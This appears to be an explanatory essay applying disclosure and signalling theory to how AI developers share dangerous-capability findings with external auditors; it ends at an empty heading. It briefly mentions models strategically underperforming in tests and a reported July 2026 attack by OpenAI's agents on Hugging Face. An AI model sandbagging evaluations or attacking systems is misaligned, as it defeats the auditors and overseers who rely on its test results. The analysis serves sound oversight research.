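# Disclosure of capability findings by AI developers to external auditors

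## The developer, the auditor and what each knows

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, helping someone make a biological weapon or automating AI research. A capability finding is a result that a developer holds about such abilities. External auditors test many of the same models, and governments and customers rely on their judgement. Auditors usually know less about a model than the company that built it, so their verdicts depend in part on what the company chooses to tell them. Economists have studied situations like this since the 1970s, mostly in job markets, insurance and the sale of goods.

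Suppose a developer is a month away from releasing a model. Its security team gives the model a set of hacking tools and forty attempts at breaking into a simulated company network, and the model succeeds twice. An earlier version, which the developer never released, did better. An auditor now gets three weeks to run its own cyber tests on the release version, with its own tools, and will then give an opinion on whether the model is safe to release. The developer has no obligation to tell the auditor about the two break-ins.

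### What the developer may hold

The developer knows its model's test scores, which an auditor may fail to reproduce. If the model's true rate of successful break-ins is two in forty, an auditor who makes ten attempts under the same conditions has a 60 per cent chance of seeing none. The developer also knows how it got its result, so the auditor's conditions will rarely be the same. Elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability by prompting, tools or further training, can make a large difference to a score. Some evaluators have had only a week, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that those with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests, build tools around the model or repeat runs that failed.

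The developer may also have stronger versions of the model, such as snapshots from earlier in training, variants that never learned to refuse harmful requests, and systems that only its own staff use. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, expect that developers might keep certain dangerous systems for internal use, where tests of public products cannot reach them.

The developer also knows which tests went badly, either because the test itself broke or because the developer disliked the result. A developer can run a test with and without its safety filters and report only the score with the filters on. Charnock and colleagues point out that this makes a system look less dangerous than it would be once somebody found a way around the filters. An outsider who reads only the published results cannot tell whether the developer softened or dropped the bad ones.

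The last item, incidents, is the hardest for an outsider to reconstruct. Apollo Research wrote in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. According to Apollo, such testing could not have caught the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluator and has an interest in wider access, but its point about timing does not depend on that interest.

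At the end of 2026, the auditors include two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which have tested models before release. Most of the others are private. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's, and that it was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consultancy Accenture. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

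Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Some of the gap remains by design. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the six METR researchers still cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture.

### The disclosure game

A simple sender-receiver game makes the incentives easier to see. The developer is the sender and the auditor is the receiver, and the set-up follows *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007).

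The AI model has a margin, x, which measures how far it is below a dangerous level of capability. The margin runs from 0 for the most dangerous model to 1 for the safest. Only the developer observes x. The auditor starts with a belief about how likely each value is, and the developer knows that belief. The developer then sends a message, which could be a full test report, a vague sentence or nothing at all. The auditor revises its belief in response and then decides.

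The decision can take two forms. In the graded form, the auditor estimates x and sets the conditions of release accordingly, requiring more safeguards and a longer delay when the estimate is lower. The auditor's loss is the square of its error, so its best estimate is the average value of x given everything it has learned. The developer's payoff equals the estimate, whatever the true value of x, so it always wants the auditor to believe that x is high.

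In the yes-or-no form, the auditor either clears the model or holds it back, and every developer wants clearance. If clearing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as holding back a safe one, the auditor should clear only models it considers at most 10 per cent likely to be dangerous. At exactly 10 per cent, the expected losses from clearing the model and holding it back are equal (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). This highest acceptable probability of danger is the clearance bar.

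Both forms simplify a good deal. A model can be close to dangerous in cyber attack and far from it in biology. And a developer that has seen two break-ins in forty attempts has only an estimate of x, though a better one than the auditor's.

### Why "our model is safe" can carry no information

Suppose the margin is either 0, for a dangerous model, or 1, for a safe one, and that 20 of 100 developers have a dangerous model. The auditor knows these proportions but not which developers have the dangerous models. Before any developer discloses anything, each model has a 20 per cent probability of being dangerous. This is above the bar, so the auditor would hold back all 100 models.

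Each developer may say "our model is safe" or "our model is dangerous", and the auditor cannot check. Suppose the auditor expects all 80 developers with safe models to say so, 15 of the other 20 to admit the danger, and 5 to lie. It then expects to hear "safe" 85 times, 5 of them falsely, so by Bayes' rule for revising beliefs, a developer that says "safe" has a dangerous model with probability 5/85, or about 6 per cent. This is below the auditor's threshold, so it clears the 85 developers that say "safe" and holds back the 15 that admit the danger.

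That arrangement cannot last, since each of the 15 would have done better by lying. Once they all lie, the auditor hears "safe" 100 times, 20 of them falsely, so the probability of danger is back at 20 per cent and the auditor holds back everyone. No developer can then gain by switching to a confession, and no auditor with this bar can gain by clearing models on a claim that everybody makes. Game theorists call this second arrangement, unlike the first, an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies and beliefs in which nobody gains by changing course and the beliefs fit what the strategies would produce.

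The claim is uninformative even when the 80 make it honestly. Sobel explains why: if every type of sender ranks the receiver's possible actions in the same order, messages that have no direct effect on payoffs cannot change what the receiver does. The claim would be equally uninformative if only 5 of the 100 models were dangerous, but the auditor's initial estimate of the risk would then be below its threshold, so it would clear all 100, including the 5 dangerous ones.

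In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) tell a story with the same structure about a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. The employer wants to give her a demanding job if it is high and an undemanding one if it is low. When each type of Sally prefers the job that suits her, she says which type she is and the employer believes her. When the demanding job pays better and both types want it, the employer has no reason to believe her. With Farrell and Rabin's payoffs and even odds on her ability, the employer gives her the undemanding job whatever she says, which leaves her worse off if her ability is high.

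The 80 developers with safe models are in her position. Brundage and colleagues describe the same problem in the AI market, where careful developers spend more on safety but less careful ones can make similar claims while spending less.

### When vague talk is informative

A developer might want the auditor's estimate to be only a little too optimistic. If the auditor waives safeguards that a model needs and somebody then uses the model in an attack, the developer may face lawsuits and lose customers.

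Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyzed how much a sender can communicate to a receiver through talk alone when their interests partly overlap. The sender in effect reports only which of several intervals the truth lies in. The closer the two sides' interests, the more informative the message can be.

In a variant of the graded game, the developer most wants the auditor's estimate to be x + 0.05, and each side loses the square of the distance between the estimate and the one it prefers. If every value of x is equally likely at the start, the most informative equilibrium has three messages: "thin" for margins below about 0.13, "moderate" for margins from there to about 0.47, and "wide" for the rest. The auditor responds with the midpoint of each interval, roughly 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. A developer whose true margin is 0.10 would like an estimate of 0.15.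 It truthfully reports "thin" because the resulting estimate of 0.07, though too low, is closer to 0.15 than the 0.30 it would get by reporting "moderate". Reporting exact figures could not be an equilibrium, because if the auditor took them at face value, every developer would add 0.05.

The intervals are narrowest at the dangerous end, where an auditor would most want precision. They get coarser as the bias grows, and at a bias of 0.25 or more the developer conveys no information to the auditor.

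Communication can fail even when the developer and the auditor have the same interests. If the auditor ignores everything the developer says, the developer has no reason to speak carefully, and if the developer speaks at random, the auditor is right to ignore it. This outcome, called a "babbling" equilibrium, always exists. Farrell and Rabin consider it absurd for two parties who share a language and have no reason to deceive each other, and they are surely right about that case.

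A real developer's interests overlap more with the auditor's if the developer would bear more of the damage from a wrong clearance, and bear it sooner. Competition reduces this overlap. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to keep a release on schedule. The basic disclosure game therefore keeps the stronger assumption that the developer always wants a higher estimate.

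### Evidence that a developer can withhold but not fake

Safe developers can escape the trap if they have verifiable evidence. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, sorts most theories of direct communication into two families. In one, the sender can lie freely, and the message is cheap talk, a claim that any sender can make and the receiver cannot check. In the other, the sender can withhold information but cannot lie about it, so a finding that is disclosed counts as verifiable evidence. When developers can disclose such evidence, an auditor may read a developer's silence as bad news, and the chain of inference that follows is called unravelling.

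Most real statements fall somewhere between the two, as Kartik says, because lying usually harms the liar in some way. Charnock and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. The attestation proved nothing, but it was not quite cheap talk, because a false one could have badly embarrassed OpenAI if discovered. In Kartik's model, where bigger lies do the sender more harm, almost every sender exaggerates and the receiver discounts the claims accordingly, so a sender that told the plain truth would look worse than it is.

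AI developers also have difficulty proving that a model lacks a capability. In Sobel's example, a pianist can prove that she plays at least as well as a given standard by playing to it, but she cannot prove that she plays no better, because the listener may suspect her of playing badly on purpose. One transcript that the auditor can rerun is enough to show that a model can break into a network. A developer that wants clearance has to show that the model cannot, and forty failed attempts do not prove that.

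The developer can document how hard it tried to elicit a capability, including the tools it used, the number of attempts and the raw logs. The more thorough the elicitation, the stronger a low score is as evidence of a wide safety margin. A verifiable finding of safety therefore has to include enough of the test record for the auditor to rule out weak testing as the explanation for the low score.

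A model may also score low because it underperforms strategically, doing worse in a test than it could. Brundage and colleagues expect this to be more likely in more capable systems. This is a measurement problem, and the developer may be as unaware of it as the auditor. Disclosure concerns what the developer knows, so if its staff noticed the model holding back and didn't tell the auditor, they would be withholding a finding like any other.

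### Two meanings of "should disclose"

Whether the developer should disclose a finding can be judged by the developer's interest or by the public's. The developer weighs the chance of clearance against the drawbacks of disclosure, which Charnock and colleagues say are mainly the risk of leaking trade secrets or security details and the staff time required. Disclosure may also benefit the developer in ways that the game leaves out. An auditor may spot a flaw before it causes a damaging incident, and a credible audit helps win over cautious customers.

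The outcomes that matter to the public are the harm a dangerous model would do after release, the benefits lost while a safe model's release is delayed, and any danger the disclosure itself creates.

The two answers often agree. In the example with 20 dangerous models, a developer that can prove its model safe gets its clearance and the public gets a safe product. They differ in the variant with 5, where a dangerous developer passes by keeping quiet and the public bears the risk. Disclosure can also serve the developer at the public's expense. A full transcript of a biology test might persuade an auditor, but it may contain details about a pathogen that would do harm if they leaked. The public would then be better off if the developer showed less of the transcript or showed it under tighter security. Anthropic says it relies on evaluators with deep access instead of publishing everything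 partly because some of the information would be useful to malicious actors.

The auditor's interests may also differ from the public's. The nine-to-one weighting behind the clearance bar is meant to reflect how much the public would lose from each kind of mistake. An auditor that depends on the developer for its next contract might quietly use a more lenient weighting, and an auditor blamed only for clearing dangerous models might use one that is too strict.

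## Theory of what silence tells an auditor

Suppose five developers have models with margins of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Each has a finding that proves its margin and can either show it to the auditor or say nothing. The auditor knows the five margins are equally likely but not which developer has which. As in the graded form of the game, every developer wants the auditor's estimate of its margin to be as high as possible.

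If the auditor expects all five to stay silent, its estimate for a silent developer is the average of the five margins, 0.5. The developers at 0.75 and 1 can get a higher estimate by disclosing. Once they do, the average of the silent group falls, so the auditor has to lower its estimate, which gives another developer a reason to disclose.

| Margins still silent | Auditor's estimate after silence | Who gains by disclosing |
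|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 and 1 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | nobody |

Only the developer with a margin of 0 stays silent, and the auditor estimates its margin at 0 whether or not it discloses. The auditor therefore learns all five margins, so unravelling is complete. The rounds are steps of reasoning and take no time, so developers who can follow them, and who expect the auditor to follow them too, disclose immediately.

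Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, used the example of a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. If an honest seller says that a box holds at least six apples, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. Grossman was mainly interested in monopolists and found that they disclose too, because buyers' suspicion puts pressure on them even without competitors. An AI developer with no close rival would be in the same position.

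Milgrom (1981) proved the result in *Good News and Bad News* for what he called games of persuasion, giving a regulated firm facing its regulator as one example. In the proof, no developer can end up with an estimate below its true margin, because it could always disclose that margin and get exactly that estimate. An auditor who reasons correctly is also right on average, so no estimate can be above the true margin either, and every estimate must equal it.

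Unravelling works less reliably when the auditor only says yes or no. In the example of 100 developers, the auditor clears the silent group only if no more than 10 per cent of its models are dangerous. If 20 developers have dangerous models, the other 80 have to show that theirs are safe to be cleared. If only 5 do, the auditor clears developers who stay silent, so the other 95 have no reason to disclose. This can last unless more than 50 of the 95 disclose. Dangerous models would then make up over a tenth of the silent group, the auditor would stop clearing it, and the remaining safe developers would have to disclose too.

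The case with 5 dangerous models has at least two equilibria, one with no disclosure and one where every safe developer discloses. An auditor may be able to move developers to the second by asking all of them for evidence and making clear that it expects to get it. It doesn't need to commit to anything in advance, because once the 95 safe developers have disclosed, it will want to hold back the 5 that haven't.

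### What unravelling takes for granted

The argument depends on a good many assumptions:

1. A finding, once shown, is genuine, and the auditor can confirm this at no cost.
2. The auditor knows that the developer has a finding, and how many it has.
3. Showing the finding costs the developer nothing.
4. The developer wants a higher estimate of x and doesn't care who else is listening.
5. The auditor can take in everything it receives.
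6. The auditor draws the right conclusion from silence, and the developer expects it to.

The theory also assumes that the developer already has its finding, although in practice the developer chooses what to test. Experiments can test whether people actually interpret silence as bad news.

Grossman stated most of these assumptions explicitly. He limited his main result to truthful statements that are free to make and free to check, and contrasted them with a doctor who would have to give a patient four years of medical school to explain his research on ulcers. Milgrom pointed out how heavily the result depends on the second assumption, which in effect lets the buyer verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know." He suggested that the assumption might be dropped by making the amount of information uncertain, but did not develop the idea.

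### When the developer may have nothing to show

A developer that shows an auditor no biology results may have run the tests and disliked the outcome, or it may never have run them. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without affecting future earnings. He answered that investors can't be sure the manager has any information, and a manager who has none can't prove it. Jung and Kwon developed this answer in 1988.

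To put this into the disclosure game, let x take any value between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood, and let p be the probability that a developer has a finding. A developer that has one discloses it if its margin is at least t, the disclosure threshold. The silent group then contains a share 1 − p of all developers who have nothing to show, with an average margin of 1/2, and a share pt who are withholding, with an average margin of t/2. The auditor's estimate after silence is the weighted average:

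[(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

A developer exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between disclosing, which gets it an estimate of t, and staying silent. Setting the expression equal to t and rearranging gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

For 100 developers, the formula works out as follows.

| p | Have no finding | Withhold a finding | Disclose | t |
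|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 1/3 |
| 0.96 | 4 | 16 | 80 | 1/6 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 9 | 90 | 1/11 |

The threshold falls slowly as p rises because it depends on the square root of 1 − p. Halving it from 1/3 to 1/6 requires the share of developers with no finding to drop from 25 per cent to 4 per cent. Even at p = 0.99, nine developers stay silent about a finding for every one that has none to disclose.

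The others' silence also lowers the auditor's estimate for that single developer. A developer that has never tested its model has an average margin of 0.5, but at p = 0.99 the auditor estimates its margin at about 0.09. This gives the developer a strong reason to run the test, which raises the question of what developers choose to find out.

An auditor can lower t by reducing its doubt about which developers have a finding. It could require every developer to run the same set of tests, or ask for computing records that show which tests each developer ran. Proof that a test took place is often easier to obtain than its result, and is enough to restart unravelling. If the auditor knows that a developer ran the biology tests, then p is 1 for that developer and t is 0. An unsupported statement that no test took place is not credible, since a developer with a bad result would make it too.

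In AI testing, a developer that ran a weak test, with little elicitation, can decide that the result doesn't count as a finding. The auditor should therefore ask about partial and abandoned tests as well as finished ones. Otherwise the effective p will be lower than the auditor thinks.

### When disclosure is costly

A developer may have good reasons to withhold a finding even when everyone knows it has one. The finding might describe how the company trains its models or contain the steps of a working attack, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely. Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) modelled such frictions as a fixed cost of disclosure. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, combine this approach with Dye's in a single framework, where a manager who has no information has an infinite cost of disclosure.

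Let c be the cost, measured in the same units as the auditor's estimate, so that a developer with a cost of 0.1 would accept an estimate 0.1 lower to avoid it. Assume again that every developer has a finding. If those with margins below t stay silent, the auditor's estimate after silence is t/2. A developer at the threshold gets t − c by disclosing, and it is indifferent when t − c = t/2. The threshold is therefore

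t = 2c.

When the cost is 0.1, the most dangerous fifth of developers stay silent, and the auditor's estimate for them is 0.1. When the cost is 0.5 or more, no developer discloses. The threshold t is twice the cost because silence becomes more attractive as more developers choose it, with any increase in t raising the auditor's estimate after silence by half as much.

A small cost doesn't always stop unravelling. In the example with five margins, a cost of 0.1 makes no difference, because the developer at 0.25 gets 0.15 by disclosing and only 0.125 by staying silent. Bertomeu and colleagues show that the same can happen with continuous distributions if extremely bad cases are common enough. The estimate after silence is then so low that everyone discloses despite the cost. The margin x can't fall below 0, so strictly it has no such extreme cases, but an auditor that takes silence as a sign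 of catastrophe could have a similar effect.

Costly disclosure leaves developers as a group worse off. The auditor's estimates average 0.5 whatever the developers do, because the auditor is right on average. If disclosure costs 0.1, four-fifths of developers disclose, and the average payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.42. Each of them gains by disclosing, because the auditor would otherwise give them a lower estimate, but developers would do better on average if none of them disclosed. An industry might therefore favour a norm of confidentiality even though most of its members have findings good enough to disclose.

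The public's interests are different again. Suppose each disclosure does the public an amount of harm h, perhaps because a leaked transcript could help an attacker, and the public's only other loss is the square of the auditor's error. If developers below t stay silent, the loss from the auditor's errors is t³/12 and the harm from disclosures is h(1 − t). The total is lowest at t = 2√h, which is 0.2 when h is 0.01. (This is a calculation from the game, not a published result.) Some silence at the dangerous end does little damage in this model, because the auditor infers that models whose developers stay silent are dangerous and is only unsure how dangerous. But the developer responds to its own loss from disclosure, c, so it will match the public's preferred threshold only by luck. If leaks hurt the public and not the developer, the developer will disclose hazardous detail too readily.

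An auditor can lower the threshold t by making disclosure less burdensome for the developer, and halving the burden halves t. It could read the finding on the developer's premises and keep no copy, or limit the material to a few reviewers with security clearance. It could also ask for the scores and test logs but not the working attack. It still needs enough detail to check the developer's summary, because a summary it can't check is cheap talk.

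Grossman's paper suggests another option when a finding is too difficult to show or check. It is hard to describe how well a car is built but easy to see whether it breaks down, so a seller can offer a warranty against breakdowns, and buyers will be suspicious of a seller who offers less than full cover. An AI developer could similarly promise to pay for a defined kind of incident. For the worst incidents, this seems a weak substitute for disclosure, because the damage might exceed what the company can pay, and the payment would come after the harm.

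Real developers face both doubt and cost, and Bertomeu and colleagues give an equation that combines them. With p at 0.75 and c at 0.1, the threshold is about 0.44, compared with 1/3 from doubt alone and 0.2 from cost alone. Of 100 developers, 58 stay silent, of which 25 have nothing to show and 33 are withholding. With these numbers, an auditor that could remove only the doubt or only the cost should remove the doubt, which would lower the threshold to 0.2.

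### Prudence and concealment look the same

Some findings are probably riskier to disclose than others. A record of failed attempts to elicit a dangerous capability is of little use to an attacker, but a record of a successful attempt may contain a working method. Dangerous findings also tend to come from a developer's newest systems, which it has the most reason to keep secret from competitors.

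Suppose the cost of disclosure is 0.2(1 − x), which is 0.2 for the most dangerous model, zero for the safest and 0.1 on average. A developer at the threshold t is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent when t − 0.2(1 − t) = t/2, so t = 2/7, or about 0.29. With a flat cost of 0.1, the threshold was 0.2. The general framework of Bertomeu and colleagues allows the cost to depend on the finding, but applying it to dangerous capabilities is an inference made here, as are the resulting conclusions.

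The auditor's estimate after silence is now 1/7. Silent developers with margins between 1/7 and 2/7 are deterred only by the cost of disclosure and would gain by disclosing if it were free. Those below 1/7 would stay silent even then, as long as the auditor's estimate stayed at 1/7. The two groups are the same size. A developer in either group can truthfully tell the auditor that the material is too dangerous to share. A developer that cared only about the public might withhold much the same findings.

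The auditor's average estimate is still correct, but the auditor doesn't know how to respond to a silent developer, since a cautious one needs a safer channel and an evasive one needs pressure. Offering the safer channel to every developer helps with both. If the auditor can reduce the risk of a leak to nearly zero, a cautious developer will accept the offer, and one that refuses can no longer give that risk as its reason.

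Something similar happens when developers differ in their costs and the auditor can't tell which is which. Suppose half of them can disclose for free and the other half at a cost of 0.2. The auditor's estimate after silence is then about 0.14. Developers with the high cost stay silent below 0.34, and those with no cost stay silent below 0.14, although the second group would all have disclosed if the auditor had known that it was free for them. Overall, 24 per cent of developers are silent, compared with 20 per cent when everyone has a cost of 0.1. Bertomeu and colleagues find that greater uncertainty about costs also reduces disclosure when costs follow a normal distribution, provided that the average cost is low enough or the uncertainty large enough. An auditor could counter this by setting one standard procedure for sensitive findings, so that developers can't plausibly claim very different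 costs.

Some evidence suggests that costs do vary this much, at least among listed companies. A model with a single fixed threshold implies that no company volunteers news below it. Bertomeu and colleagues studied 19,060 annual observations of companies whose managers could forecast the next year's earnings, and found that the forecasts included bad news of every size. Their fitted model put the average cost of disclosure at 1.8 standard deviations of earnings per share, with a spread of 4.0. Taken literally, those figures mean that the cost was negative about a third of the time, so managers gained from disclosing apart from any effect on the share price.

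The estimate assumes that the cost of disclosure doesn't depend on how good or bad the news is. The paper shows that the costs can't be determined from the data without this assumption, which is probably false for dangerous capabilities. Still, the paper gives auditors a reason to be careful when a developer seems candid. A developer that volunteers one alarming result may have found that particular result easy or useful to reveal, and may be withholding others.

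### When customers and investors are listening

A developer might gain from revealing a dangerous capability if somebody wants to buy it. A security company would pay more for a model that is good at breaking into networks, and investors may take the same skill as a sign that the developer is ahead. Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein studied this kind of problem in 1988, for firms that signal to the capital market and the product market at once. The version below extends the fixed-cost game to an AI developer, and its results do not come from their paper.

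Suppose the developer discloses in public, so that the auditor and the market see the same finding and form the same estimate, E, of the margin x. The market values capability, which is 1 − x. If b is the weight the developer puts on the market's estimate of capability relative to the auditor's estimate of safety, the developer's payoff is E + b(1 − E), which equals b + (1 − b)E.

When b is below 1, the developer still wants a high E, but less strongly than before, so it is less willing to disclose. The threshold becomes 2c/(1 − b). With c at 0.1 and b at 0.5, developers stay silent below 0.4, twice the threshold when only the auditor sees the disclosure. Fewer developers disclose because a finding that would reassure the auditor disappoints customers. A moderate commercial interest in capability therefore leaves the auditor worse off.

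When b is above 1, the pattern reverses. The developer wants both audiences to think its model is powerful, and only developers with weak, safe models stay silent. At b = 1.5 and the same cost, every developer with a margin below 0.6 discloses. The auditor then learns about exactly the capabilities that a developer would have withheld if the auditor were the only audience. If b is between 0.8 and 1.2, the two motives nearly cancel out, disclosure is never worth the cost, and no developer discloses.

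Promising confidentiality can help or hurt, depending on b. If the auditor promises to keep findings from the market, b drops to zero and the threshold returns to 0.2. That is an improvement if b was 0.5. If b was 1.5, the promise removes the developer's only reason to reveal a dangerous finding, and developers below 0.2 stop disclosing. An auditor can't observe b, but it can usually see whether a company is selling the capability or using it to raise money. It would do well to read the company's sales material as well as offer a confidential channel.

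A claim in a sales pitch is cheap talk, and a developer with a high b has a reason to exaggerate. But high ability is easier to prove than its absence. So when a company advertises a skill like breaking into networks, the auditor can ask for the test behind the claim, and the company would find it hard to explain a refusal.

The model also wrongly puts usefulness and danger at opposite ends of one scale. A developer can often advertise its coding scores but say nothing about cyberattack capability, leaving the auditor to guess how closely the two are related.

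### Choosing among many results

The discussion so far assumes that each developer has a single finding, but an actual developer may have run hundreds of tests. Milgrom considered a listener who knows how many results there are but can only take in some of them. In equilibrium, the sender shows the most favourable results, and the listener assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. If a developer has forty results and the auditor has time for ten, the developer will show the ten most favourable. Knowing this, the auditor won't be too optimistic on average, but it will learn a lot less than it would from all forty. It could do better by picking the ten itself.

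The situation changes when the auditor doesn't know how many results there are. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (Antić and Pei, 2026) models a long line of people who each get one new result, inherit whatever the previous person chose to pass on, and decide what to pass on to the next. Each wants the next person to be optimistic. The main examples are parents telling children and managers telling new workers that hard work pays, but successive teams at a company that brief each other on a model would fit too. As messages become more likely to get through, people become more selective, and in the limit they pass on only the most favourable kind of result.

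This is the reverse of Dye's model, where a sender that is more likely to have evidence withholds less of it. In that model, a developer that shows its one finding has nothing left to hide. Here, every good result a developer shows also suggests that it has run more tests, some of which may have gone badly.

Antić and Pei show that part of their analysis carries over to a single meeting between a sender and a receiver, which is closer to an audit. Suppose a safe model gets a clear pass in 50 per cent of tests, a narrow pass in 30 per cent and a fail in 20 per cent, while a dangerous model gets them in 20, 20 and 60 per cent. A safe model is one and a half times as likely as a dangerous one to get a narrow pass, so a narrow pass taken alone is good news. Suppose also that the developer shows all its passes and hides its fails, and that after each result the developer has another with probability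 δ.

If δ is 0.5, the developer has one result on average. By the formula, showing one more narrow pass multiplies the odds that the model is safe by about 1.17, so the developer shows it. If δ is 0.9, the developer has nine results on average, and the same narrow pass multiplies the odds by about 0.84 because it is also evidence of more hidden fails, so the developer is better off hiding it. The change happens at a δ of 5/7. Above that, a developer that uses the same rule for all its results will show clear passes or nothing.

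A developer that tests heavily may thus show a smaller range of its results than one that tests little, and a folder of only clear passes doesn't prove that an AI model is safe. But an auditor needn't prefer developers that test less. In the most informative of the equilibria where people apply a constant rule, Antić and Pei's model still has the next person learning more as communication improves. The model has other equilibria, including one in which nobody passes on anything, and the paper's strongest results depend on ruling out some odd beliefs about unexpected messages.

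The remedy is for the auditor to find out how many results there are. If the developer must enter every test in a numbered register before running it, an auditor who sees six results out of nine knows that three are missing and can assume the worst about each. This restores Milgrom's original assumption, so the developer again has a reason to disclose everything.

### When the auditor reads badly

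Auditors with a week or two to read a long technical report will misread some of it. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) finds that developers may well disclose more to such readers than to readers who make no mistakes. In its model, a firm pays a fixed cost to disclose its value, and investors see that value plus random noise. If the cost is low enough, every firm discloses, however bad its news, for instance when the cost and the noise are each as large as one standard deviation of firm value.

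A reader who is bad at evaluating disclosures can't tell a mediocre discloser from a good one. A firm just above the threshold for disclosure therefore benefits from disclosing, because it is mistaken for a better firm, whereas if it stayed silent the reader would know it was among the worst.

At higher costs the model has two equilibria, one with more disclosure and one with less. In the one with less, a higher cost reduces disclosure, as it does in Verrecchia's model. In the one with more, a higher cost increases disclosure, because the gap between what disclosing and silent firms get has to grow to cover the cost, and it grows when only the very worst firms are silent. Following the advice to lower the cost of disclosure could therefore reduce disclosure in that equilibrium.

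The conflict is probably not serious for an auditor. When values have a lower bound, as x does, the effect occurs only over a limited range of costs. Firms also prefer the equilibrium with less disclosure, and *Random Disclosure Costs* argues that managers could bring about such an equilibrium by persuading investors to view silence more favorably. However, the noise paper leaves open which of the two equilibria would prevail.

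Their point about poor readers is more useful, as an extreme case of the graded game shows. Suppose the auditor understands nothing in a developer's report and can tell only whether the developer submitted one. If developers above t disclose, the auditor's estimate is (1 + t)/2 for those that do and t/2 for those that don't. The difference is 0.5 whatever t is, so at any disclosure cost below 0.5 every developer submits a report. The auditor then estimates 0.5 for each of them, the same as if nobody had disclosed, and so has learned nothing. More time and better technical staff might not increase the number of reports an auditor receives, and could even reduce it, but without them the reports are of little use.

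## Theory of what a developer chooses to find out

A developer that doesn't want to report a bad result can test in ways that are unlikely to produce one. The unravelling argument starts from findings that developers already have, but developers also decide which tests to run, how much effort to put into eliciting the model's capabilities and how often to repeat a run. They make those choices knowing what they will have to tell the auditor afterwards.

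### How a duty to disclose can stop testing

Suppose tests are free and the auditor can't see whether a developer has run one. If disclosure is voluntary and the auditor reads silence as a hidden bad result, a developer can only gain by testing, because it can disclose a good result and is no worse off with a bad one than if it had never tested. Every developer therefore tests, and the auditor's reading of silence is correct.

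If a well-enforced law makes developers hand over any result they have, a developer that says "we did not test" becomes believable, because it would have had to show a bad result. The auditor then goes back to its initial belief about the model, which may be good enough for the developer. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that sellers who can test their products will skip testing, and so disclose nothing, only if disclosure is mandatory, a result they called paradoxical.

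Suppose 5 out of 100 developers have a dangerous model, and a test always identifies these models correctly. No developer knows whether its model is dangerous until it runs the test. If developers must disclose what they find, their choice to run the test depends on the standard a model must meet to be cleared.

| Clearance bar | Chance of clearance without a test | Chance of clearance with a test |
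|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 100 per cent | 95 per cent |
| 3 per cent | 0 | 95 per cent |

If 5 of 100 models are dangerous, an untested model has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous. An auditor that accepts risks of up to 10 per cent will clear it, so testing can only hurt the developer. No developer tests, and the auditor clears all 100 models, including the 5 dangerous ones. The 10 per cent limit is based on treating clearing a dangerous model as nine times as bad as holding back a safe one, so the public loses as much as if the auditor had held back 45 safe models. If the limit is 3 per cent, the auditor refuses untested models, and every developer tests.

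Voluntary disclosure doesn't guarantee a better outcome at the 10 per cent bar, but it allows an equilibrium in which all 95 safe developers disclose, which a duty to disclose removes. An auditor could threaten to refuse untested models, but the threat works only if the auditor can bind itself to carry it out. Otherwise, when a developer truthfully reports that it ran no test, the auditor puts the probability of danger at 5 per cent and prefers to clear the model.

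The duty to disclose discourages testing where people already think the danger is small. If auditors become less worried about a class of models after a few uneventful years, developers lose their reason to keep testing it, and nobody finds out whether the danger is still small.

Patients face a similar choice when they must show insurers the results of any genetic test they have taken. Schudy and Utikal (2012) compare this duty with voluntary disclosure and list New Zealand, the UK and Germany as countries that imposed it. In AI, METR reportedly named the same disincentive in a 2025 list of what companies should share.

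All this requires the auditor to believe a developer that claims ignorance. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) assume that a private auditor can't certify that a firm has no information, because it can't discover what the firm knows. They assume that the state can sometimes find out, because it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath. A private AI auditor that relies on a contractual duty to disclose may therefore doubt a developer that claims to have run no tests, which makes ignorance less attractive to the developer.

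An auditor can also create a duty to disclose without meaning to. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) point out in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* that a buyer can ask a silent seller, "Did you investigate and get bad news?" If the law requires a truthful answer, disclosure is no longer voluntary. Asking a developer to attest that none of its internal results contradict the auditor's findings works in much the same way, and a developer with no internal results can truthfully sign.

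### Developers that already suspect the answer

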